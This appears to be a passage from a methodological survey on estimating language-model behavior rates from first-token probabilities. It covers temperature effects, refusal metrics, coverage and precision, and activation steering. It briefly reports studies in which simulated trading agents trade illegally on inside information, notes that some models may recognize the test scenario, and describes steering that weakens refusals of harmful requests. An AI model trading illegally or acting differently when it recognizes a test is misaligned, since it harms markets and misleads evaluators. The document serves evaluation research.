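where sₜ is the text before token t. The numerators are the same. But the product in the second denominator depends on the reply, since different replies pass through different texts. The two distributions are therefore equal only if that product happens to be the same for every possible reply.

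The product also determines which replies gain probability. If the model gives all the probability to one token, Z(s) is 1. If it splits the probability equally between tokens and α = 2, Z(s) is 0.5 for two tokens and 0.1 for ten. Dividing by a smaller Z(s) gives a larger result, so compared with sharpening whole replies, a low temperature favors replies that pass through positions where the next token is uncertain.

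Karan and Du illustrate this with replies of two tokens. Rescaled to add up to 1, the probabilities in their example are 0.444 for "ab" and 0.278 each for "ba" and "bb", while "aa" never occurs. With α = 2, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.5, the results are:

| Reply | Original | Low temperature at each token | Whole replies sharpened |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.444 | 0.390 | 0.561 |
| ba | 0.278 | 0.305 | 0.219 |
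| bb | 0.278 | 0.305 | 0.219 |

Lowering the temperature made the most probable reply, "ab", less common because b is the more probable first token (0.556), even though its probability is split between two replies. Greedy decoding would choose b first and never produce "ab". If "ab" were the only reply that showed some behavior, the behavior rate would fall from 44% at temperature 1 to 39% at temperature 0.5 and 0% under greedy decoding.

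### The correction depends on what can follow

Several papers from 2026 work out exactly what low-temperature sampling leaves out. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, proved that to sharpen whole replies one token at a time, the next token must have a probability proportional to

p(v | s)^α · ζ(v), where ζ(v) = Σ P(c | s, v)^α over all completions c.

The first factor is ordinary low-temperature sampling. The second, ζ(v), is 1 if only one completion can follow v, and shrinks as the probability spreads over more completions. In the two-token example, ζ is 1 for *a* and 0.5 for *b*, so *a* becomes the more probable first token. Nothing can follow the last token of a reply, so ζ has no effect there and the two methods agree.

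Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, express the correction as a comparison between two candidate tokens. Sharpening whole replies instead of tokens multiplies the odds of a against b by

exp[(α − 1)(H(b) − H(a))].

H is the Rényi entropy of order α, a measure of how spread out the possible completions are after each token. In the example, H is 0 after a and log 2 after b, so the odds double. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) note in *Reasoning with Sampling* that the two distributions can be arbitrarily far apart even for two-token replies. The same example shows this in the limit of zero temperature, where low-temperature sampling always starts with b and sharpening whole replies always gives "ab".

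This correction cannot be computed from the first-token distribution because it depends on all the tokens that might follow. Ji and colleagues estimate it by sampling completions after each candidate token. Karan and Du instead generate a reply and repeatedly resample parts of it, accepting or rejecting each change so that the results approach the sharpened distribution.

Even sharpening whole replies can make the more common behavior less common. Suppose three replies with probabilities of 0.2 each show a behavior, and one with a probability of 0.4 doesn't. With α = 2, the behavior rate falls from 60% to 43%, because sharpening shifts probability toward the single most probable reply. In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) found that this effect can lower accuracy. When they sampled several solutions to each problem and took the most common answer, sharpening with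 α = 4 lowered the score in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 percentage points. The same α also changed the distribution far more on some problems than on others.

### Predicting a low-temperature rate from first tokens

At temperature T, the behavior rate is still a weighted average over first tokens, but both parts of it now depend on T:

R_T = Σ p_T(v) Q_T(v).

We can calculate p_T(v) exactly from the first-token logits. The continuation rate Q_T(v) is harder to calculate, because the temperature also changes every later token. Suppose that in the example with rates of 10% after a and 90% after b, a single second token decides the outcome each time. At temperature 0.2, the probability of b falls from 0.40 to 0.12. The continuation rates also change, to almost 0 after a and almost 1 after b, so the behavior rate is 12%. Using the old continuation rates would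 give 19%.

A continuation rate can even move the other way, and this can't be predicted from the first token alone. Suppose 20 different tokens can follow b, each with a probability of 0.045, and all of them lead to the behavior, while one other token has a probability of 0.10 and leads away from it. The continuation rate is 0.90 at temperature 1, 0.80 at temperature 0.5, and 0.27 at temperature 0.2. Under greedy decoding it is 0, because the token that leads away is the most probable.

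Forced continuation solves the problem if the researcher samples the continuations at the temperature of interest. Jaipersaud and Creager's constants of 0.034 and 0.981, for example, come from actions sampled at temperature 0.7. Predicting the rate at temperature 0 or 1 would require measuring the constants again, although constants so close to 0 and 1 may not change much.

### Refusals across random seeds

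Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how consistently four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters refuse harmful requests. He sent each model 876 requests at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each. (A seed is the number that starts the random number generator, so different seeds normally give different samples.) A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labeled every reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the share of requests on which the five seeds didn't all get the same label:

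| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Average | 7.8% | 19.4% |

The figures for temperature 0 are not all zero because neither greedy decoding nor the judge was perfectly repeatable. Llama gave exactly the same text for all five seeds on 73.4% of requests, but Qwen 2.5 did so on only 17.6%, probably because of the rounding differences described earlier.

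Larsen used the identical replies to estimate the judge's noise. Among the 154 requests on which Qwen 2.5's five replies matched exactly, the judge gave mixed labels to 9. At least 9 of the model's 81 label changes at temperature 0 were therefore judge errors. There may be more, because this check can't detect judge noise on requests where the replies differed. If the judge was equally inconsistent on those, noise alone would produce about 50 label changes. For Llama, the judge gave mixed labels to only 1 of 643 requests with identical replies. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably added to the noise.

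The rise between temperatures 0 and 1 is well supported for Llama, but we can learn little about Qwen 2.5 from its figures at temperature 0. Larsen couldn't run the same check for the other two models.

These percentages measure how often samples disagree, not how often the model shows a behavior. If a model complies with a request 10% of the time and refuses otherwise, five samples will disagree 41% of the time, and more samples would disagree more often. More disagreement also doesn't imply more compliance. Full compliance was least common at temperature 1, at 3.0% of replies, though Larsen suggests that some high-temperature replies may have been too incoherent to count as help. Many label changes involved partial compliance. Across all 20 combinations of temperature and seed, 24.9% of requests had more than one label, but counting partial compliance as refusal reduces this to 11.4%.

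### Insider trading and factual recall

The average rate can also change sharply with temperature. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) ran a published scenario in which a simulated trading agent can trade illegally on inside information. They sampled 300 replies from each model at every temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, without top-p truncation.

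DeepSeek V3.1 made the illegal trade in 5.3% of runs at temperature 0 and 53.3% at temperature 0.6, and the rate declined at higher temperatures. Qwen3 235B's rate rose from 1.7% to about 30%, with more than half of the increase between temperatures 0 and 0.3. Mistral Small 3.2's rate stayed between 59% and 76%, falling slightly as the temperature rose. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B stayed at zero, although Libert and colleagues caution that these models may have learned to recognize this scenario.

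One possible explanation for the DeepSeek and Qwen results is that the most probable path avoids the trade but many less probable paths lead to it. Libert and colleagues didn't trace where the paths separate, so they couldn't confirm this. Testing DeepSeek only at temperature 0 would have underestimated its rate at 0.6 by a factor of ten. The rates also varied by 3–10 percentage points between repeats of the same measurement, and lowering the temperature didn't reduce this variation.

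Temperature hardly affects some behaviors. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested four recent open models at temperatures 0 and 1 on 1,094 questions about obscure knowledge. The share of questions with complete recall changed by less than half a percentage point in every model. This could mean that the models' answers were mostly certain, or that gains on some questions canceled losses on others.

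### Repetition loops

Repetition is the clearest example of a behavior that low temperatures cause. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, write 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each decoding method. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times. Greedy decoding produced repetitive passages 74% of the time, while sampling at temperature 1 without truncation did so 0.2% of the time, about the same rate as in human text. With top-k sampling (k = 40), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 raised the rate from 0.8% to 8.9%.

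Later chat models looped less, but the problem returned with reasoning models. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) sampled 20 solutions to each of 60 competition math problems at temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted a solution as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 tokens at least 20 times. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning looped in 76% of its solutions, and the 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37%. Looping became less common as the temperature rose and largely disappeared at the higher settings. It was also more common on hard problems. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its solutions to the hardest problems and 13% of its solutions to the easiest.

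Pipis and colleagues proved that this can happen even if steps in the training data usually make progress. Suppose the right next step has probability 1 − p in the training data, and going back to an earlier step has probability p. If the model can't distinguish the right step from n − 1 wrong ones, its best prediction gives each of those n steps a probability of (1 − p)/n. With p = 0.3 and n = 5, each new step gets 0.14 and going back gets 0.30. Sampling at temperature 1 would take a new step 70% of the time, but greedy decoding would always go back.

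They then trained a small transformer on a puzzle with this structure, in which it had to find the one path out of five that led to a goal. When the training examples included some exploration of wrong paths, the model almost never reached the goal with greedy decoding, but it did so 72% of the time at temperature 1. The higher temperature got the model out of the loop, but the model still hadn't learned the right path, and its solutions were 2.7 times as long as those of a perfect learner.

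Both GPT-2 and reasoning models also become more likely to continue a phrase each time it repeats, so a small change in the chance of entering a loop can greatly affect the rest of the reply. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) notes that developers usually recommend temperatures of 0.6 to 1 for reasoning models, partly because of such loops. Testing a reasoning model with greedy decoding may therefore measure loops that its users would rarely see.

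### What to report with a behavior rate

The maximum reply length and the rule for extracting answers are easy to overlook, but both can change measured accuracy. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, varied only the maximum reply length for Qwen3-8B on grade-school math problems, using greedy decoding. Accuracy was 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens, 52% with 256 and 93% with 1,024, because shorter limits cut off most replies before the answer. Verma also scored one fixed set of replies with three rules for finding the final answer in the text, and accuracy ranged from 55% to 90% depending on the rule.

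The software can have hidden defaults too. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same models with greedy decoding in six different programs. One reasoning model's accuracy on the same math problems ranged from 61.9% to 78.5%. Ollama, which scored lowest, applied a repetition penalty by default, which makes tokens less probable if they have already appeared. Turning the penalty off raised accuracy by 11.7 percentage points. Ollama also added an extra token at the start of the prompt, and removing that token raised accuracy by 7.4 points.

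To make a behavior rate meaningful to others, researchers should therefore state:

- the exact model, its numerical precision and the full prompt, including any system prompt and chat template;
- the temperature, the top-k and top-p values, the order in which the software applies them and any repetition penalty, even if these are defaults;
- the maximum reply length and the share of replies that reached it;
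- the number of samples per prompt and the seeds;
- the software and its version, the hardware and the batch size or, for a model behind an online service, the provider and the date;
- the judge, its instructions and its own decoding settings.

Anyone reporting a first-token effect should also say whether they computed the probabilities before or after applying temperature and truncation. Near a truncation cutoff or a tie between tokens, the two sets of probabilities can differ by more than the effect.

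## Which first tokens should be tracked?

Measuring a continuation rate for every token in the vocabulary would take too much computation. Researchers instead choose a few tracked tokens, which often begin replies that show the behavior, and use their total probability as a stand-in for the behavior rate. Refusal is the main example here, because chat models tend to refuse in a few stock phrases.

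### The refusal metric

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) needed a quick way to compare many interventions on 13 open chat models. They noticed that each model begins most of its refusals with one of a few phrases, such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". For each model family, they listed the first tokens of those phrases. The list had only one token, usually "I", for four of the five families, and two, "I" and "As", for Qwen.

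If P is the combined probability of the listed tokens at the start of the reply, then

refusal metric = log(P / (1 − P)).

This is the log-odds of P, which is 0 when P is 0.5, 2.9 when P is 0.95 and 6.9 when P is 0.999. Unlike a logit difference, it compares the tracked tokens with every other token in the vocabulary.

Arditi and colleagues used the metric for screening. They removed harmful prompts with negative scores and harmless prompts with positive scores, and ranked candidate steering directions by average score on small validation sets. For their main results, they generated complete replies, searched them for common refusal phrases, and used a second model to check them for harmful content.

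In a plot for Gemma 2B, the metric separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. *SDialog* (Burdisso, Baroudi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast in Llama-3 8B. "I" had an average first-token probability of 0.95 on harmful prompts, while the most probable first token on harmless prompts was "Here", at 0.26.

Both results compare kinds of prompt rather than comparing refusals with other replies. This distinction makes little difference if the model refuses nearly every harmful prompt and answers nearly every harmless one, but it matters more for borderline prompts or once an intervention changes how the model responds.

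### Coverage and precision

Two numbers describe how well a set of tracked tokens matches a behavior. Coverage is the share of replies with the behavior that open with a tracked token. Precision is the share of replies opening with a tracked token that show the behavior. Precision equals the average continuation rate of the tracked tokens, weighted by each token's probability.

If R is the behavior rate, then R × coverage and P × precision are both the probability that a reply opens with a tracked token and also shows the behavior. Therefore

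R = P × precision / coverage.

So P equals the behavior rate R whenever coverage and precision are equal, even if both are low. With both at 0.6, the replies that the set misses offset the ones it wrongly includes. An intervention can make coverage and precision unequal, so a match between P and R in the unmodified model is only weak evidence that the two will change together.

Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, published the counts needed to work out both numbers. They sampled open-ended answers to 3,668 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity at temperature 0.7, with 8 or 10 answers per question. The last three rows of the table follow from their counts:

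| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked tokens | "I" | "I", "As" |
| Refusals | 3,713 | 375 |
| Other replies | 32,967 | 28,969 |
| Refusals that open with a tracked token (coverage) | 99.5% | 94.4% |
| Other replies that open with a tracked token | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Precision | 87% | 60% |
| Refusal rate | 10.1% | 1.3% |
| Replies that open with a tracked token | 11.6% | 2.0% |

The tracked token overstates the refusal rate only slightly for Llama, but by more than half for Qwen. Very few of Qwen's non-refusals open with "I" or "As", but refusals were so rare that these non-refusals make up 40% of replies with a tracked opening. If Qwen refused half the time and the same percentages of refusals and non-refusals had a tracked opening, precision would be 99%. Precision measured on one set of prompts therefore doesn't carry over to another, and an intervention that changes the refusal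 rate will usually change precision too.

The coverage figures are probably somewhat too high. Epifantsev and colleagues identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I can't", so they were more likely to find refusals that begin with "I" than other refusals.

### Ranking prompts is easier than estimating a rate

In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) tracked a longer opening, "I can't", in Llama-3.2-3B. They generated replies to 11,000 prompts and labeled them using a language model and human review. About 88% of refusals began with "I can't", but the probability of this opening predicted only moderately well which prompts the model would refuse (AUROC 0.764).

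AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen refused prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one. Here, about one such pair in four was in the wrong order. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Coverage can be much better than AUROC because it ignores the prompts that the model answers. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged, and even a perfect AUROC wouldn't show that P is close to the refusal rate.

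Habibi and colleagues also report that the log-probability of "I can't" was low even on prompts the model refused, and the cutoffs in the models they fitted to it were between −25 and −29. A log-probability of −28 means less than one chance in a trillion, and it is hard to see how a phrase that opens most refusals could be that unlikely. Until someone explains this discrepancy, both the 88% and the 0.764 are uncertain.

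Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024) made a more direct comparison in *Toxicity Detection for Free*. They sampled 100 replies from Llama 2 to each of 100 toxic and 100 benign prompts, and counted how many replies to each prompt began with a refusal phrase. They then compared this frequency with the logit of "Sorry" as the first token. When they split the prompts at the median of each measure, 86% fell on the same side of both medians (chance would give 50%), but the correlation between the two measures was weak.

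The choice of token may be one reason. Arditi and colleagues tracked "I" for Llama 2, so "Sorry" may open only a small share of its refusals. Hu and colleagues also used the raw logit because it worked better for their purpose, but raw logits can't be compared between prompts the way probabilities can.

The goal was to detect toxic prompts, and the first token did this at least as well as sampling. A threshold on the logit of "I" that flagged none of the 100 benign prompts still flagged 24 of the toxic ones. No such threshold on the sampled refusal frequency flagged any toxic prompts, because Llama 2 apparently refused some benign prompts in all 100 samples. A token score can therefore be very good at recognizing a kind of prompt and still be a poor estimate of how often the model refuses it.

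The same distinction applies to *Do Stop Me Now* (Kainan and Zychlinski, 2025). The paper gave a simple classifier the whole first-token distribution, or the top 20 tokens for two models behind online services, rather than tokens chosen by hand. The classifier sorted about 3,000 chats into refusals, thanks, greetings and ordinary conversation with 97–99.8% accuracy. But the paper labeled chats by the type of prompt and counted every harmful request as a refusal, so the accuracy doesn't show how well the distribution predicts actual refusals.

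Some of the ordinary requests that landed near the refusals lacked necessary information, such as a request to translate "the sentence below" with no sentence below it. The models replied that they couldn't help. A first-token measure may therefore count a reply that asks for missing text as a refusal on safety grounds.

### How a token set fails

The most obvious problem is that "I" can begin both a refusal and an offer to help, as in the earlier example with "can" and "can't". An intervention that makes the model more likely to help could therefore raise the refusal metric. Tracking the second token as well doesn't always solve this. In Llama-3.2-3B, "I can't" is three tokens, and the first two are the same as in "I can".

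A refusal can begin with many different tokens, including "I", "Sorry", "As" and "Unfortunately". If the tracked set contains only "I", an intervention that replaces "I'm sorry" with "Sorry" looks like a large drop in refusals. Informative tokens are also hard to guess. Hu and colleagues trained a classifier on all first-token logits to detect toxic prompts. With the full training set, it gave "Sorry" a weight near zero, while "Unable" and "Cannot" were in the top 1% of the vocabulary.

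Choosing the intervention with the lowest refusal metric may unintentionally select one that merely blocks the word "I". Arditi and colleagues guarded against this by excluding directions from the last fifth of the model's layers, where an edit could act almost directly on the opening tokens. Habibi and colleagues studied how training examples affect refusal, and added "I can't provide this." to the start of the refusals in those examples to match the phrase they were tracking. Training on such examples could instead raise the tracked probability by teaching the phrase, even if the model didn't refuse more often.

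Changing the format can also move probability out of the tracked set. Epifantsev and colleagues gave Llama multiple-choice versions of questions it usually refused in open-ended form. Telling it to answer with only a letter lowered the probability of "I" from about 0.5 to 0.05 and raised that of the correct letter to about 0.75. They counted a multiple-choice question as refused if the top token wasn't one of the answer letters, so this result doesn't show what Llama would have written after the letter in a longer reply.

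*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) tracks two sets of first tokens. Its score is the log of the combined probability of refusal tokens minus the log of the combined probability of compliance tokens. The score is useful for measuring which way the model leans, but it ignores tokens outside both sets. If the probability of each set falls from 0.40 to 0.04, the score stays at 0, even though 92% of replies now start with some other token.

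Tokenization also causes errors. Straight and curly apostrophes give different tokens, so Habibi and colleagues added the probabilities of both versions of "I can't". Likewise, a letter with a space before it can be a different token from the letter alone. Token numbers differ between models. For example, "I" is number 306 in Llama-2's vocabulary and 40 in Llama-3's. Decoding the chosen numbers back into text is an easy way to check them.

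In reasoning models, the tokens to track come later, because these models write their reasoning before their answer. Weng and colleagues measured how much the feed-forward layers widened the gap in their score between harmful and harmless prompts in six Qwen reasoning models. The layers' contribution was weak a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then jumped at the position just before the visible answer. That position is the natural place to read the tracked tokens' probabilities, but these depend on the reasoning the model has just written. To estimate how often the model refuses in normal use, a researcher has to sample many chains of reasoning and average over them. Kainan and Zychlinski instead inserted an empty reasoning block, which takes much less computation but measures how the model would answer without reasoning.

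### Answer letters that don't match the answer

In multiple-choice tests, the answer letters are known in advance, so they are the obvious tokens to track. The usual method takes whichever of "A", "B", "C" and so on has the highest first-token probability as the model's answer. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration that this can go badly wrong with chat models. The paper compared the top letter with the option the model chose in its written reply, using six Llama 2 and Mistral models, greedy decoding and ten orders of the options for each question.

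On 414 survey questions about public issues, the two answers differed in up to 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model, compared with 13.3% for the largest. Many of the mismatches were refusals, but a considerable share had nothing to do with safety. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the results were:

| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy from text | Accuracy from first token |
|---|---|---|---|
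| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |

Comparing averages isn't enough. For the first Mistral model, the two accuracy scores differ by less than one percentage point, but the two sets of answers differ on about one question in seven.

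These mismatches arise because the method compares only the letters' probabilities, even when all of them are low. Suppose "Sure" has a probability of 0.90, "C" 0.06 and "A" 0.04. The method records "C", but 90% of replies open with "Sure" and could go on to choose any option. Adding up the letters' probabilities would reveal the problem, because they total only 0.10.

Telling the model to start its answer with a single letter reduced the mismatch on the survey questions in five of the six models. Showing an example of the format increased the mismatch in five of the six models, compared with the strict instruction. The example ended in "Answer: C", and the largest Llama 2 model then had "C" as its top letter about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the strict instruction, while its written answers remained much more evenly spread.

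Later researchers looked for better ways to get a letter as the first token. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) point out that the most likely first token can be a letter without being the model's answer, as when "A" begins "A possible answer could be C". They started each reply with a fixed phrase, "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:", and read the next token. This raised all eight models' average accuracy over 14 tests, by 1.8 to 25.9 percentage points. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on MMLU rose from 33.9% to 72.1%. Asking for a letter in the prompt worked almost as well for Gemma 2 9B on MMLU, but it lowered Mistral Nemo's accuracy on the same test from 65.1% to 58.1%.

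This is good evidence that reading the letters at the ordinary first position can badly underestimate what a model knows. It doesn't make the letter a measure of what users would see, because the model is now continuing a phrase it might never have written. (Ruscio and Thompson's worked examples, which made factual answers start at the first token, served a similar purpose and have the same limitation.)

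Even with a perfect prompt, some disagreement would remain if the model samples its replies. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025), which examines tests of whether models use the right pronouns for people, shows that the minimum disagreement between the two kinds of test depends on the probability of the top token. If that probability is 0.7, a single sampled reply will differ from the top token 30% of the time. Comparing the token's probability with the rate over many samples, rather than with one reply, fixes this.

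### Weighting tokens by what follows them

Instead of deciding whether each token belongs in the set, a researcher can give it a weight equal to its continuation rate. For one prompt, the steps are:

1. Sample complete replies with and without the intervention, and have the judge label them.
2. List the first tokens of both groups of replies. Add any token whose probability changes a lot, even if it never appeared in the samples.
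3. Insert each token on the list and sample many continuations. If the intervention stays active or edits the prompt's activations, do this both with and without it.
4. Multiply each token's probability by its continuation rate and add up the results, separately for each condition.
5. Add up the probability of all the tokens not on the list. The true rate is at least the total from step 4, and at most that total plus this remainder.

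The probabilities and the continuations must use the same temperature and truncation as the rate being estimated. If the refusal rate among the replies from step 1 is far outside the calculated range, the prompt format, the decoding settings or the tokens may be wrong.

Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the intervention affects only the choice of first token:

| Opening | Probability without | Probability with | Continuation rate |
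|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| "Sorry" | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| "Here" | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| "While" | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| All others | 0.05 | 0.05 | unknown |

Tracking only "I" gives a fall of 30 percentage points, and tracking "I" and "Sorry" together gives a fall of 10. But the weighted total rises from 0.491 to 0.585, because many of the replies that now open with "While" are also refusals ("While I understand your interest, ...").

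The other tokens have a combined probability of 0.05 in both conditions, so the refusal rate lies between 0.491 and 0.541 without the intervention and between 0.585 and 0.635 with it. The intervention therefore raises the rate by between 4.4 and 14.4 percentage points. If the full distributions show that only 0.01 of probability moved among the other tokens, the range narrows to 8.4–10.4 points. These ranges exclude sampling error. With 100 continuations per opening, the standard error of the change is about 1.5 points.

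Now suppose that the intervention stays active and lowers the continuation rate of "I" from 0.80 to 0.50. The weighted total with the intervention is then 0.525, and the change could be anywhere from a fall of 1.6 points to a rise of 8.4 points. Using the old continuation rates would have given a wrong answer that looked certain. To determine the direction of the change, the researcher would have to measure more of the other openings.

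Online services often return only the 20 most probable tokens, which leaves part of the distribution unknown. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) fills in missing answer letters by dividing the leftover probability equally among them, capping each share at the probability of the least likely letter that did appear. According to the paper, these equal shares don't limit what the letters' true probabilities could be. But a missing token's probability can't exceed either the 20th token's probability or the total leftover probability. If the top 20 tokens add up to 0.97 and the 20th has a probability of 0.001, the missing tokens have a combined probability of 0.03, but none can exceed 0.001.

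Using the same continuation rates for many prompts saves a lot of computation, but it is safe only if the rates hardly vary between prompts, as in Jaipersaud and Creager's experiment with letters and tool calls. This is worth checking on a sample of prompts first.

### When one token is not enough

Tracking a longer opening helps when a common first token has a continuation rate far from both 0 and 1. In the invented example, suppose "I" continues as "I cannot" 75% of the time and as "I can" 25% of the time. "I cannot" always leads to a refusal, and "I can" does in one case out of five ("I can see why you ask, but ..."), which gives "I" the continuation rate of 0.80 in the table. If the intervention makes the two openings equally likely, the continuation rate of "I" falls to 0.60, even if the openings' own continuation rates stay the same. Tracking the two longer openings reveals this change,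 which tracking "I" alone would miss.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) estimates refusal by adding the probabilities of a list of longer openings, such as "I cannot", "I'm not able" and "It is not appropriate". The sum is valid only if no phrase on the list is the beginning of another, because otherwise a reply that opens with the longer phrase is counted twice. The method also assumes that a reply is a refusal exactly when it starts with a listed opening, so weighting by continuation rates is still worthwhile.

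It makes sense to extend the most probable openings first and stop once every opening has a continuation rate near 0 or 1 or is too rare to matter. For some behaviors, reaching that point would take too many openings to be manageable. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) started solutions to grade-school math problems with each of the 20 most probable first tokens. In the base version of Gemma4-31B, which had no chat training, the share of correct solutions fell from 70% after the most probable token to 55% after the 20th. In the chat version, the top token had nearly all the probability, but solutions were about equally likely to be correct after any of the 20. An intervention could completely reorder those 20 tokens by probability with almost no effect on accuracy, so tracking any set of them would not predict how often the model gets the answer right.

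## Do token scores and open-ended replies agree in tests of steering and in-context learning?

Researchers often test steering with multiple-choice questions, comparing the probabilities of the answer letters with and without it. In 2026, two studies also had judges score open-ended replies that models wrote under the same kind of steering. The two measures agreed for some behaviors but not others.

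### How contrastive activation addition works

Both studies used contrastive activation addition (CAA), a common way to compute a steering direction. It starts from questions with two answers, one that shows the behavior and one that doesn't. For sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, a question might include the user's political opinion. One answer then endorses the opinion and the other disagrees. The researcher runs the model on each question twice, once with each answer attached, and saves the activations at the answer's position in a chosen layer. With N questions, the steering direction is

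v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ),

where h⁺ᵢ is the activation for the answer to question i that shows the behavior, and h⁻ᵢ is the activation for the other answer. The subtraction removes much of what the two runs have in common, such as the topic of the question. Steering with a positive multiple of v should produce more of the behavior, and steering with a negative multiple should produce less.

The usual score is computed on new questions in the same format. Each prompt lists the two answers as options A and B and stops just before the model's choice. The question's score is σ(d), where d is the logit of the letter whose answer shows the behavior minus the logit of the other letter. The behavior's score is the average over all questions.

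CAA works quite reliably by this measure. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, computed directions for seven behaviors in four open chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj chose the layer and strength on one set of questions and tested them on another. The average gain was 0.125 on the first set and 0.124 on the second. The gain almost disappeared with random directions of the same length, and with directions computed after randomly swapping the answers in about half the pairs. CAA therefore finds something specific to each behavior, and its effect carries over to new questions in the same format.

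### Open-ended replies under the same steering

Raj then kept the layers, directions and strengths fixed and gave each model 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviors. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored every reply from 0 to 4 without knowing which model had written it or under what steering. The average scores were:

| Behavior | Negative steering | No steering | Positive steering |
|---|---|---|---|
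| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as the multiple-choice results would suggest. Negative steering reduced refusal, but positive steering didn't increase it. Steering in either direction slightly raised the score for hallucination, which here means making up facts or accepting a false premise.

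The hallucination directions still worked on new questions when the model had to choose between two given answers, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain why they failed when it had to write its own. Raj also applied them to 150 two-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The probabilities moved in the intended direction in seven of eight cases (two directions in each of four models), by 3.5 to 9.2 percentage points.

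In open-ended tests, Llama 3.1 sometimes failed to finish its reply within 4,096 tokens, a problem that letter probabilities can't show. This happened on 7 of 24 prompts under negative refusal steering and 5 of 24 under positive hallucination steering. Raj dropped these prompts from the comparison for that model, so the averages leave out some of the worst effects.

These averages don't measure how often a behavior occurs, since a rise from 2.29 to 2.77 could come from slightly more flattery in most replies or much more in a few. Each condition also had only one greedy reply, and nobody compared the judge's scores with human ratings. Raj limited the steering strength to keep the models' accuracy on three other tests from falling by more than 3 percentage points. Stronger steering might have changed refusal and hallucination more clearly while reducing accuracy further.

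### A second comparison, with Llama 2

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested the published CAA directions for the same three behaviors on two versions of Llama 2 Chat. Three judge models scored 918 open-ended replies from 0 to 10, and the researchers used the median score. In the table, the multiple-choice margin is the log-probability per token of the option that shows the behavior, minus that of the other option. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

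| Behavior | Model size | Change in multiple-choice margin | Change in judged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 7 billion | +2.82 | +0.29 (−0.65 to 1.24) |
| Hallucination | 13 billion | +3.81 | +2.72 (1.66 to 3.82) |
| Refusal | 7 billion | +2.80 | −0.36 (−0.96 to 0.04) |
| Refusal | 13 billion | +3.76 | +0.10 (−0.16 to 0.44) |
| Sycophancy | 7 billion | −0.29 | +1.74 (1.00 to 2.55) |
| Sycophancy | 13 billion | −0.66 | +0.49 (−0.04 to 1.13) |

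The multiple-choice results suggest that the refusal direction works well and the sycophancy direction doesn't work at all, but the open-ended replies suggest the opposite. In the smaller model, the refusal margin rose by 2.80, which multiplies the odds of the refusing option by at least 16, yet the replies contained no more refusal than before.

Errors by the automated judge are an unlikely explanation. Two people scored 180 of the replies without knowing the model or the steering strength, and a third settled large disagreements. The human and automated scores correlated at 0.93 overall and 0.88 for refusal.

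A ceiling effect could partly explain the refusal result. If the unsteered models already refused most of the prompts outright, positive steering could not have added many refusals. One of the three judges recorded essentially no change in refusal, which fits this explanation. A ceiling effect is less likely in Raj's experiment, where the unsteered average was 2.62 out of 4, although that average could come from a mixture of full refusals and full answers.

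### Why the studies disagree on hallucination

Both studies found that positive steering made open-ended replies more sycophantic but didn't make the models refuse more. They differ on hallucination, and their designs differ in several ways:

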